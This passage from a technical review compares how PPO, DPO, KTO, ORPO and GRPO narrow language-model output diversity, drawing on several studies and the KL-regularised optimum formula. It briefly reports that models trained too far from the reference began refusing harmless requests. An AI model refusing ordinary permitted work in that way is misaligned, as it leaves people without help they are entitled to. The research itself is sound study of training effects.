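In 2026, Janiak and colleagues tested the methods on instruction following, again using LLaMA-7B, which was then three years old. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, was newer and about ten times as large. They trained PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO models from AlpacaFarm's SFT model, each for five passes (epochs) through a mixture of 9,686 instruction examples and 10,796 safety examples. For best-of-16, they used the reward model they had trained for PPO.

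Proactivity, one of the five measures, means offering a harmless alternative when refusing a harmful request. The score for every measure except diversity is mostly the share of answers that the judge rated at least as good as a reference answer, though the safety score also counts wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance. The judge matched human annotators 98% of the time on safety but only 63% on conciseness.

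The following scores are for a harder test set in which each instruction has several steps. Safety and proactivity were measured on a separate set of harmful requests. The temperature was 1.0.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety | Proactivity | Averaged diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.758 | 0.580 | 0.388 | 0.005 | 0.498 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.829 | 0.373 | 0.506 | 0.042 | not measured |
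| PPO | 0.754 | 0.550 | 0.984 | 0.328 | 0.498 |
| DPO | 0.850 | 0.296 | 0.980 | 0.747 | 0.490 |
| KTO | 0.858 | 0.379 | 0.773 | 0.235 | 0.496 |
| ORPO | 0.811 | 0.529 | 0.694 | 0.192 | 0.509 |

Safety scores range from 0.39 to 0.98, but the diversity scores all lie between 0.49 and 0.51. On this evidence, a developer could choose a method for its safety or brevity and ignore diversity. However, the diversity score that Janiak and colleagues report for best-of-16 repeats the SFT model's score, and they leave the individual diversity metrics for best-of-16 blank in their detailed results.

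The narrow range is partly a result of averaging. Janiak and colleagues describe the score as the mean of Sentence-BERT diversity, NLI diversity and EAD, but their figures match the mean of Sentence-BERT diversity and EAD alone. On the AlpacaFarm test prompts, for example, the SFT model scored 0.258 on Sentence-BERT diversity and 0.680 on EAD, which average to the published 0.469. After preference training, the two metrics often moved in opposite directions. On the same prompts, DPO lowered Sentence-BERT diversity to 0.246 and raised EAD to 0.702, so its average was slightly higher than SFT's even though its answers had become more alike in meaning.

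The summarisation scores contain a more serious error. The published average for Reddit posts at a temperature of 1.0 is one minus the mean, which reverses the order of the methods. PPO had the lowest Sentence-BERT diversity and EAD on these posts but has the highest published average. ORPO was the most diverse on both metrics but has the lowest average.

NLI diversity would not have separated the methods either. Janiak and colleagues removed contradiction from the metric, so that it depends on the probability that one answer entails another, weighted by how similar the answers are. Two contradictory answers can therefore score about the same as two unrelated ones, since neither pair involves entailment. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, all five models scored between 0.61 and 0.65.

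Sentence-BERT alone gives a clearer result:

| Method | AlpacaFarm prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | Multi-step instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.211 | 0.370 |
| PPO | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.209 | 0.340 |
| DPO | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.362 |
| KTO | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.346 |
| ORPO | 0.260 | 0.308 | 0.212 | 0.375 |

Janiak and colleagues summarise this as a loss of diversity for every method except ORPO. That is right for DPO and KTO, which are below SFT on all four test sets, but PPO is below SFT on two and above it on the other two. PPO's average over the four is almost the same as SFT's (0.279 against 0.282). Most of the differences are small, and the confidence intervals they computed are for the judge's scores, not for diversity, so it is hard to tell which diversity differences would appear again in a second training run. However, KTO's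 diversity fell by about a third, from 0.288 to 0.195, on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from several public sources, and a drop that large is unlikely to be noise.

Temperature had a much larger effect on diversity than the training method did. Janiak and colleagues tested two settings, 0.1 and 1.0. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, the SFT model's Sentence-BERT diversity rose from 0.069 at the lower temperature to 0.258 at the higher one, and KTO's rose from 0.069 to 0.216. At the lower temperature, the scores for SFT, PPO, DPO and KTO were within 0.001 of one another, because each model's output was close to its single most likely answer.

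The higher temperature lowered conciseness on the multi-step instructions by 9.8 percentage points for best-of-16 and 6.1 for KTO, but factuality on that test set did not fall for any method. Janiak and colleagues conclude that tuning the temperature can partly offset the effect of preference training on diversity, but their data do not really test this. At a temperature of 1.0 for all models, the DPO and KTO models were still less diverse than the SFT model. Testing whether they could match its diversity would require raising their temperature above 1.0 and checking that the answers remained good.

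Janiak and colleagues repeated parts of their evaluation with a newer model, Qwen2, but did not report diversity scores for it, so their evidence on diversity comes only from LLaMA-7B.

### Five objectives and four kinds of training data

Karouzos and colleagues used more recent base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, and compared five preference objectives: PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They mainly studied whether a model trained in one domain performs well in another. For summarisation, the original domain was Reddit posts and the new one was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They measured the diversity of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of the news articles.

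They trained each model for one epoch with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. DPO and KTO used β = 0.1, PPO used 0.01, and ORPO's preference term had a weight of 0.1. They ran four versions of the comparison, with different data for the SFT and preference stages. In one, both stages used Reddit data. In two others, the preference stage still used Reddit data, but the SFT stage used either news summaries or a mixture of news and Reddit.

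The last version used no human preferences. A much larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article. Karouzos and colleagues marked these as preferred and the original human-written summary as rejected, without asking anyone to compare them. They later ran their judge, GPT-5-nano, on 200 of these pairs from both the summarisation and question-answering tasks, and it chose the teacher's summary in 96.5% of the news pairs. DPO, KTO and ORPO trained directly on the teacher's data. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on that data to score the summaries written by the model being trained.

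Sentence-BERT diversity, with sixteen summaries per article at a temperature of 1.0, was as follows:

| Training data | SFT | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit for both stages | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| News SFT, Reddit preferences | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mixed SFT, Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
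| Teacher's news data for both stages | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With Reddit data alone, every preference method reduced diversity. PPO and DPO roughly halved it, GRPO and ORPO reduced it by between a quarter and a third, and KTO by only about a tenth. The SFT baseline of 0.46 may be an unfair standard, though, because that model had never trained on news, and its summaries of news articles beat the human-written ones only 36% of the time. Some of its diversity may have come from varied errors. When the SFT stage included news articles, the baseline fell to 0.30 or 0.31 before any preference training, and its win rate rose to between 55% and 57%. ORPO's score of 0.32 with Reddit data alone is therefore about the same as that of an SFT model trained on news articles.

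After SFT on news alone, the preference methods hardly changed the diversity scores. DPO, KTO and ORPO matched SFT to two decimal places on EAD, Sentence-BERT and NLI diversity. The learning rate was low and training lasted only one epoch, so these methods may have left the model close to where it started. The win rates on news fit this explanation, because the three offline methods improved on SFT's 54.9% by only one or two percentage points.

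With the teacher's data, diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for SFT and the three offline methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO. SFT on the teacher's summaries had already lowered diversity to 0.07 before any preference training, so the offline methods account for little of the drop. Outputs from PPO and GRPO were about three times as varied, at 0.22 and 0.25.

Karouzos and colleagues read this as evidence that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity, probably because the model explores different answers during training. But PPO and GRPO must have added diversity rather than preserved it, because they started from the SFT model, which scored only 0.07. For PPO, the added diversity may partly reflect poorer summaries, since its win rate was 61%, compared with 83% for the SFT model. GRPO's win rate was 80%, so a fall in quality is a much less likely explanation for its diversity score.

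The claim also fails on the Reddit data, where PPO had the lowest semantic diversity of all six models and KTO, an offline method, had the highest after SFT. Averaged over the four versions, PPO and ORPO both score 0.25. In these results, whether a method is online or offline poorly predicts how much diversity it keeps. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from the teacher's data.

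The methods rank in yet another order on EAD. With Reddit data for both stages, EAD was 0.86 for SFT, 0.75 or 0.76 for the three offline methods, 0.68 for GRPO and 0.63 for PPO. DPO's summaries thus had more varied wording than GRPO's but were more alike in meaning. With the teacher's data, EAD was between 0.51 and 0.53 for SFT and the offline methods, and 0.62 for both online methods.

Low diversity is easier to defend in summarisation than in story-writing. With the teacher's data, NLI diversity among sixteen summaries of an article fell from just above 1 to about 0.9, which means that the summaries entailed one another more often than they contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues consider this desirable because contradictions between summaries of the same article suggest that some of them are wrong.

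Similarity between summaries of different articles is harder to defend. Karouzos and colleagues give three examples from the model trained with DPO on the teacher's data, summarizing articles about food trends, tourism on Greek islands and the rules of football. All three summaries began with "The article discusses", continued with what the author argued, advised or described, and ended with what the article "also recommends". The repetition would look very strange if the summaries appeared together, yet the model won 78.5% of its comparisons with human-written summaries, far more than the SFT model trained only on Reddit posts.

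The judge could not detect the repetition because it considered one article at a time. It chose the summary that better covered the important points without irrelevant detail, and a fixed template can do well at this on every article. The per-input scores in the table would also miss the repetition if the model varied its summaries of each article within the template. An across-input score, such as the one Kirk and colleagues used, would test for it more directly.

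### Why the results conflict

The Sentence-BERT scores from the three comparisons are not on a common scale, because Janiak and colleagues used a different embedding model from Karouzos and colleagues, and the texts also differ. Comparing each method with the SFT model from the same experiment is safer. In the table, the ranges for Janiak and colleagues cover their four test sets, and the figures for Karouzos and colleagues come from the version that used Reddit data for both stages.

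| Change from SFT | Kirk and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues | Karouzos and colleagues | Agreement, and differences that could explain a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, semantic | Large fall; 69 to 87% for OPT | −8 to +5% | −54% | Conflict: β of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.01; summarisation or instruction data |
| DPO, semantic | Not tested | −2 to −11% | −48% | Same direction, different size: β is 0.1 in both, but data and base model differ |
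| KTO, semantic | Not tested | −4 to −32% | −11% | Both show a fall, but KTO ranks last in one and best of the preference methods in the other: β of 0.5 and 0.1; data; base model |
| ORPO, semantic | Not tested | 0 to +7% | −30% | Conflict: preference weight of 0.5 and 0.1; data; base model |
| EAD | Large fall for PPO | Mostly a small rise | −12 to −27% | Conflict: type of task and length of answer |
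| NLI diversity | No meaningful change for LLaMA-7B | Small changes | Small changes, largest for DPO | Broad agreement, with three different versions of the metric |

The KL penalty does not clearly explain why PPO results differ between studies. Janiak and colleagues used the highest β and found almost no loss of diversity. They had raised it because models that moved too far from the reference model began to refuse harmless requests. But when Kirk and colleagues varied only β, higher values gave less diversity. β is also hard to compare between papers, since it weighs the penalty against the reward, and two reward models may produce scores on quite different scales.

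The DPO results are a better test of this explanation because the two comparisons trained DPO in similar ways. Both used the same KL setting (β = 0.1) and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Janiak and colleagues made five passes through about 20,000 examples, and Karouzos and colleagues made one pass through about 92,000, so the models processed similar numbers of examples. Yet the diversity loss from DPO was at most 11% in one comparison and 48% in the other, a difference that the KL setting and the amount of training do not explain.

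The kind of training data fits the results better. The large losses occurred in models whose preference training consisted entirely of summaries, except for KTO's 32% fall on AlpacaEval, which followed training on instruction and safety examples. A model that trains on one task may learn to use one format, while a mixture of instructions calls for many. Janiak and colleagues suggest that instruction data may explain their small differences, and Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful differences between their instruction-following models. Those models share a base model and an SFT stage with the ones in the later comparison, so the two null results for PPO support each other.

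Kirk and colleagues had blamed the long answers that instructions call for. The later results count against this, at least as a full explanation. When Janiak and colleagues gave their instruction-trained models Reddit posts to summarise, the diversity losses were still only 8% for PPO, 6% for KTO and 2% for DPO. The training data seems to have mattered more than the test task.

Another possibility is that the instruction-following models had less variety to lose. AlpacaFarm's SFT stage used answers written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, while the TL;DR summaries came from Reddit users. The teacher experiment shows that SFT on a model's writing can severely narrow the outputs before preference training begins. If something similar happened in AlpacaFarm, a small loss relative to SFT would be weak evidence of how varied the final model's outputs were. None of the three comparisons can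 separate this explanation from the effect of the task, because the models trained on instructions were also the ones that had learned from another model's answers.

The base model cannot explain why Kirk and colleagues disagree with Janiak and colleagues about PPO, because both groups used LLaMA-7B. It might contribute to the conflicts over KTO and ORPO, where the newer comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, but the settings and data also changed. Random variation between training runs might also explain the smaller gaps. Kirk and colleagues saw little variation between random seeds for the SFT and PPO versions of OPT, which is some evidence that PPO is stable but no evidence about KTO or ORPO.

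## Why would the training objective narrow the outputs?

PPO and DPO both start from the aim of earning a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The distribution that best meets this aim has an exact formula, so we can calculate how varied a model's answers would be if training worked perfectly. With common settings, they would often vary little. The formula is the same for both methods, so it cannot by itself explain why one loses more diversity than the other.

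### The best possible distribution

For a single prompt, the KL penalty is an average over the trained model's own answers of $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The quantity to maximise is therefore

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

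$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. When we substitute that into $J$, the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes $Z$ as well:

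$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a user asks for a name for a café, and the reference model gives either of two names with a probability of 50%. The reward model scores the first name 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the odds become $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so the optimum is to give the first name 88% of the time and the second 12%. The result depends heavily on β:

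| β | Odds in favour of the first name | Split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5 / 47.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73 / 27 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88 / 12 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.995 / 0.005 |

A gap of 0.1 might be no more than an error in the reward model, but the optimum magnifies it all the same.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and β drops out. If the reference model gives the first name 80% of the time and the second 20%, the optimal policy does too, at any penalty strength. The rarer name becomes more likely only if its reward is higher. At β = 0.05, it needs a reward advantage of $0.05 \times \log 4$, or about 0.07, to become as likely as the first. With an advantage of 0.1, the split becomes 35 to 65, which is more even than the original. Preference training can therefore increase diversity if the reward favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

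### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Researchers have often presented the KL penalty as the protection against lost diversity. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) introduces it as the obvious solution to "distribution collapse". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the model cannot collapse onto a single answer if the reference model gives every answer some probability. The optimum then also gives every answer some probability, because an exponential is never zero.

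The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little. In the last row of the table, the second café name still has a probability above zero, yet a user would have to ask roughly 22,000 times to expect to see it once. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) better describes the penalty's role. Maximising the expected reward creates the pressure to collapse. The penalty only opposes that pressure, and how strongly it does so depends on careful tuning.

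GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimal solution to the training objective is a narrow distribution. They call this target distribution multimodal if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. A low KL penalty weight β rules this out when rewards differ even slightly. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another. When correct answers all earn the same reward, as in much mathematics training, the target still has a single peak if the reference model strongly favours one of them.

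They tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either digit in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one digit. In most runs that digit was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

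This collapse is more extreme than the formula predicts. The two digits earn equal rewards, so the optimum keeps their starting ratio, and a model that began by giving both should still give both. Some runs must also have settled on 2, which the objective alone cannot explain because the ratio at the optimum is the same in every run.

A likely reason is that a low β barely penalizes changes in the ratio between the digits. If a model starts from an even split, abandoning one digit adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty is 0.0007 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Chance differences in which digit the model samples could easily outweigh this penalty, and the model can no longer receive a reward for a digit it stops sampling.

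GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy raises the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that every answer above a quality threshold is equally likely at the optimum. Many runs on the number task then came close to an even split, which is good evidence that the choice of target matters. On open-ended chat prompts, the benefit depended on the metric. Expectation-adjusted distinct rose from 0.50 with GRPO to 0.54 and 0.57 with two versions of the remedy. The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.14 and 4.62, though each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.25. Semantic diversity did not improve. It was about 0.19 with GRPO and both versions of the remedy, compared with 0.22 for the starting model.

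### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty discussed so far is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers. A forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers. Lambert describes how the two usually differ when a model is fitted to a target. Forward KL penalises the model wherever the target has probability and the model does not, which encourages the model to cover all of the target's peaks. Reverse KL counts only the places where the model puts probability, so the model can concentrate on one peak and miss the others.

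If this contrast explained the loss of diversity, researchers could try to fix the loss by changing the divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to the reverse KL that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the field has overlooked other divergences as a solution.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. The contrast holds when a model is too simple to fit its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks, and then minimising either divergence leads to the same place. Replacing the penalty with a forward one changes the target itself, to

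$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This target can also have a single peak, and it also keeps the reference model's ratio between answers with equal rewards.

The direction of the penalty still matters in the café example. At β = 0.05, the forward penalty gives a split of 81 to 19 and the reverse penalty gives 88 to 12. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty gives 95 to 5 and the reverse penalty gives 99.995 to 0.005. The outputs narrow under both penalties as the penalty weakens, but much more slowly under the forward penalty because its formula has no exponential.

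The direction of the KL divergence may also matter during training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that reverse KL can move probability onto only some of the desired answers within a few training steps, even when the model could represent all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument concerns the end of a perfect training run, so it does not rule out this narrowing in a run that stops early.

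GX-Chen and colleagues say that GRPO's usual implementation may apply a forward KL penalty by accident. They cite *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), which seems to use "forward" and "reverse" the other way round. If GRPO does apply a forward penalty, its optimum differs from PPO's even with the same reward and the same β.

### Minority answers

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to questions on which people disagree. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a model that maximised the reward with no penalty would give the first answer every time.

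The KL penalty softens this, but it rarely reproduces the 51–49 division in people's preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that division corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(51/49)$, or about 0.04. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy matches the 51–49 division at β = 1, but favors the preferred answer 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

An uneven reference model can override the preferences. If 70% of people prefer the second answer but the reference model gives the first 99% of the time, the optimal model at β = 1 still gives the first answer 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences almost disappear. They show that neither a perfectly accurate reward model nor a different divergence from the same broad family would prevent it.

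Their evidence that reference models are this lopsided is weaker. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one response in a pair was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest length could be the cause. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a response ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely, even if it expresses the same opinion. A model can also word an opinion in many ways, so the probabilities of two responses are weak evidence of how often it expresses each view.

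The reference model also helps keep the outputs coherent. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy (the spread of the model's probabilities), OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value that high suggests mostly nonsense. They had to reintroduce the reference model to identify plausible responses.

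### A preference for typical text

In these examples, the reward is independent of how likely the reference model is to give an answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the two are connected because annotators favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people judge text to be better and more truthful when it is easy to process. Their model of the reward is

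$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term, with α as the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Any positive α makes the exponent on the reference model larger than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the exponent is 2, an 80-to-20 split between two equally good answers becomes 94 to 6. Without the bias, the split would stay at 80 to 20.

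*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful, on average. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

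However, equally correct answers can differ in quality, since some are clumsy or hard to follow. A base model may assign such answers a low probability for the same reasons that people find them unhelpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which generated text was worse when its likelihood was very high or very low. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

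The size of the effect is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. At β = 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly gives an exponent of 6.7, which would narrow the outputs severely. If 0.57 is the weight on a per-token average, it has to be divided by the answer's length, and the exponent for a 200-token answer is only 1.03. The ratings are better evidence that the bias exists than that it causes most of the narrowing.

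Replacing annotators with a language model might not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes work by Wataoka and colleagues (2024) in which a judge seemed to prefer its own writing because it preferred text that was easy for it to predict. A model's win rate with such a judge could rise as the model's answers became more typical.

### What the explanations predict about the methods

DPO shares PPO's optimum because its loss comes from the same formula. The loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so the $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel. With unlimited preference data covering every possible answer and a model able to fit it, DPO would reach the same distribution as a perfect PPO run with the same reward and β.

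Measured differences between PPO and DPO must therefore come from β, training that stops short of the optimum, whether the answers are fixed or freshly sampled, or estimation error. Fixed data matters because DPO's loss includes only the answers in its dataset and does not directly control the probability of any others. PPO scores the model's current outputs, but it depends on a reward model that may score unfamiliar answers incorrectly. Estimation error need not reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that SFT on a limited sample can leave a model either less or more varied than its target.

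The shared optimum does predict one difference, between PPO and best-of-N. Best-of-16 can return an answer only if it is among the sixteen samples, so it can make that answer at most sixteen times as likely. For example, it can raise an answer's probability from 0.1% to at most 1.6%. PPO at a low β has no such limit, which fits the near-identical summaries that Kirk and colleagues obtained from their largest PPO model.

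Their experiments with the KL penalty fit the theory less well. As β rises, the optimum approaches the SFT model, which was far more varied than their PPO models, yet per-input diversity fell as they raised β. Incomplete training seems a more likely explanation for this fall than the optimum. Karouzos and colleagues saw diversity increase when they applied PPO and GRPO to a very narrow SFT model. This is possible in theory, but only if the reward favoured the rarer summaries, and their results do not show whether it did.

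Typicality bias and an uneven reference model predict narrowing in general, but give little indication of which method should narrow outputs most, because methods trained on the same preferences from the same checkpoint share the same bias and imbalance. Neither explains why KTO lost the most diversity in one comparison and the least of any preference method in another. The optimum also gives no direct prediction for ORPO, because ORPO has no reference model or β. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the formula applies only with a KL penalty, which some training with automatically checked rewards does not use.

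β differed between methods within the comparisons themselves. If the rewards were on the same scale, a reward gap of 0.1 would turn an even split into 73 to 27 for DPO in both recent comparisons, where its β was 0.1. For PPO, the split would be 99.995 to 0.005 at Karouzos and colleagues' β of 0.01, but 56 to 44 at Janiak and colleagues' β of 0.4. The measured losses lean the same way. PPO lost slightly more semantic diversity than DPO when Karouzos and colleagues trained on Reddit data alone, and less on average in Janiak and colleagues' tests.

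Setting β to the same number for every method is not enough for a fair comparison. Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO rescales rewards when it divides by each group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 becomes 1, roughly as if β were ten times smaller for that prompt. Stopping early acts like a larger β, because it leaves the model closer to where it began. If two methods run at different effective values of β, a difference in their diversity can't be attributed to the methods alone, because one method run at two values of β could produce the same difference.

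## Is the method the cause, or its data and starting checkpoint?

Each stage of training has its own data. If a model's answers are less varied after DPO, the cause could be DPO's loss, the preference pairs, or the SFT checkpoint that DPO started from. Karouzos and colleagues had already seen the same five methods give very different results when they changed the training data. In April 2026, the same three researchers took a different approach to the question in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, their study of Olmo 3.

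### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The study covers 13 of these checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters. They all descend from one base model by one of three routes, or lineages.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage was DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by a variant of GRPO with automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty.

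The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so they had already learned from the two teachers. It used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Their DPO stage drew on the same pool of prompts as Think's but had about 260,000 pairs, some of which came from longer conversations or were chosen by a GPT model. Their reinforcement learning stage was the same as Think's.

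RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six models were trained with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

The researchers sampled sixteen answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that ranged from school mathematics to stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning traces first, so the scores describe only the final answers. The table gives the average change in Sentence-BERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

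| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct models end up with almost equally low output diversity. But a researcher who had only the Think models would attribute nearly all of the lost diversity to SFT, while one who had only the Instruct models would attribute a good part of it to DPO.

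The figure of −38 can mislead because Instruct started from the model that Think's SFT stage produced, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT stage raised this to 62%, with an increase on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT therefore removed most of the diversity with one dataset and restored some of it with another. Some of the restored diversity was of doubtful value. In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, diversity rose from 0.08 to 0.22, but the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the human-written one fell from 97% to 20%.

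RL-Zero's 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because training that barely changes a model's answers can be expected to preserve their variety. The RL-Zero models won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's stories, and they solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems, against 56% for the base model.

### Why DPO looked harmless in one lineage

DPO lowered Instruct's diversity score by 23 points, from 62, and Think's by only 4, from 38. The study's explanation is that SFT had already narrowed Think's outputs, which left little for DPO to remove. Think's lower starting score accounts for part of the difference, but DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's diversity (37%) than of Think's (11%).

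The individual tasks are more informative than the averages:

| Task | Think, before and after DPO | Instruct, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.083 → 0.059 | 0.223 → 0.075 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.090 → 0.064 | 0.282 → 0.083 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.095 → 0.076 | 0.218 → 0.068 |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 0.109 → 0.081 | 0.112 → 0.095 |
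| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.240 → 0.205 | 0.276 → 0.225 |
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.191 → 0.165 | 0.172 → 0.154 |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | 0.160 → 0.154 | 0.129 → 0.122 |

On the first three tasks, Instruct started DPO with more than twice Think's diversity, lost at least two-thirds of it and finished close to Think. On the other four, the lineages started at similar levels and lost similar amounts. We would expect this pattern if the starting checkpoint determined most of DPO's effect. One exception is MBPP, another set of programming tasks, where Instruct fell from 0.111 to 0.073 while Think rose slightly from 0.081. The lineages also used different preference pairs, which could account for some of the gap between them.

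The DPO stage that removed two-thirds of Instruct's variety on CNN and Daily Mail articles also raised the model's win rate from 20% to 95%, so much of the lost variety may have been among poor summaries.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also proposes a mechanism. If a model is already narrow, the preferred and rejected answers both lie close to what it would write anyway, so DPO's updates are small. The form of the loss gives this only limited support. DPO weights each pair's update by

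$$\beta\,\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

Before the first step, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a weight of β/2, however narrow the model is. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, so a narrow model may not assign a high probability to both answers. Updates could still be smaller for a narrow model, because a token with a probability already near 1 has little room to rise, but that depends on how closely the fixed answers resemble the model's own.

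### What else differed between the lineages

Think and Instruct differ in format as well as data, since only Think reasons before it answers. To test whether this reasoning step reduced diversity, the researchers made the Think models skip it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the models' weights.

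Their detailed results agree for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. At the SFT stage, the Think model without reasoning was slightly more varied than the Instruct model on both. Format may therefore explain part of the difference between the lineages on summaries. But the final Think model's win rate on the CNN and Daily Mail articles fell from 98% to 50% without reasoning, so the extra variety may have come from worse summaries.

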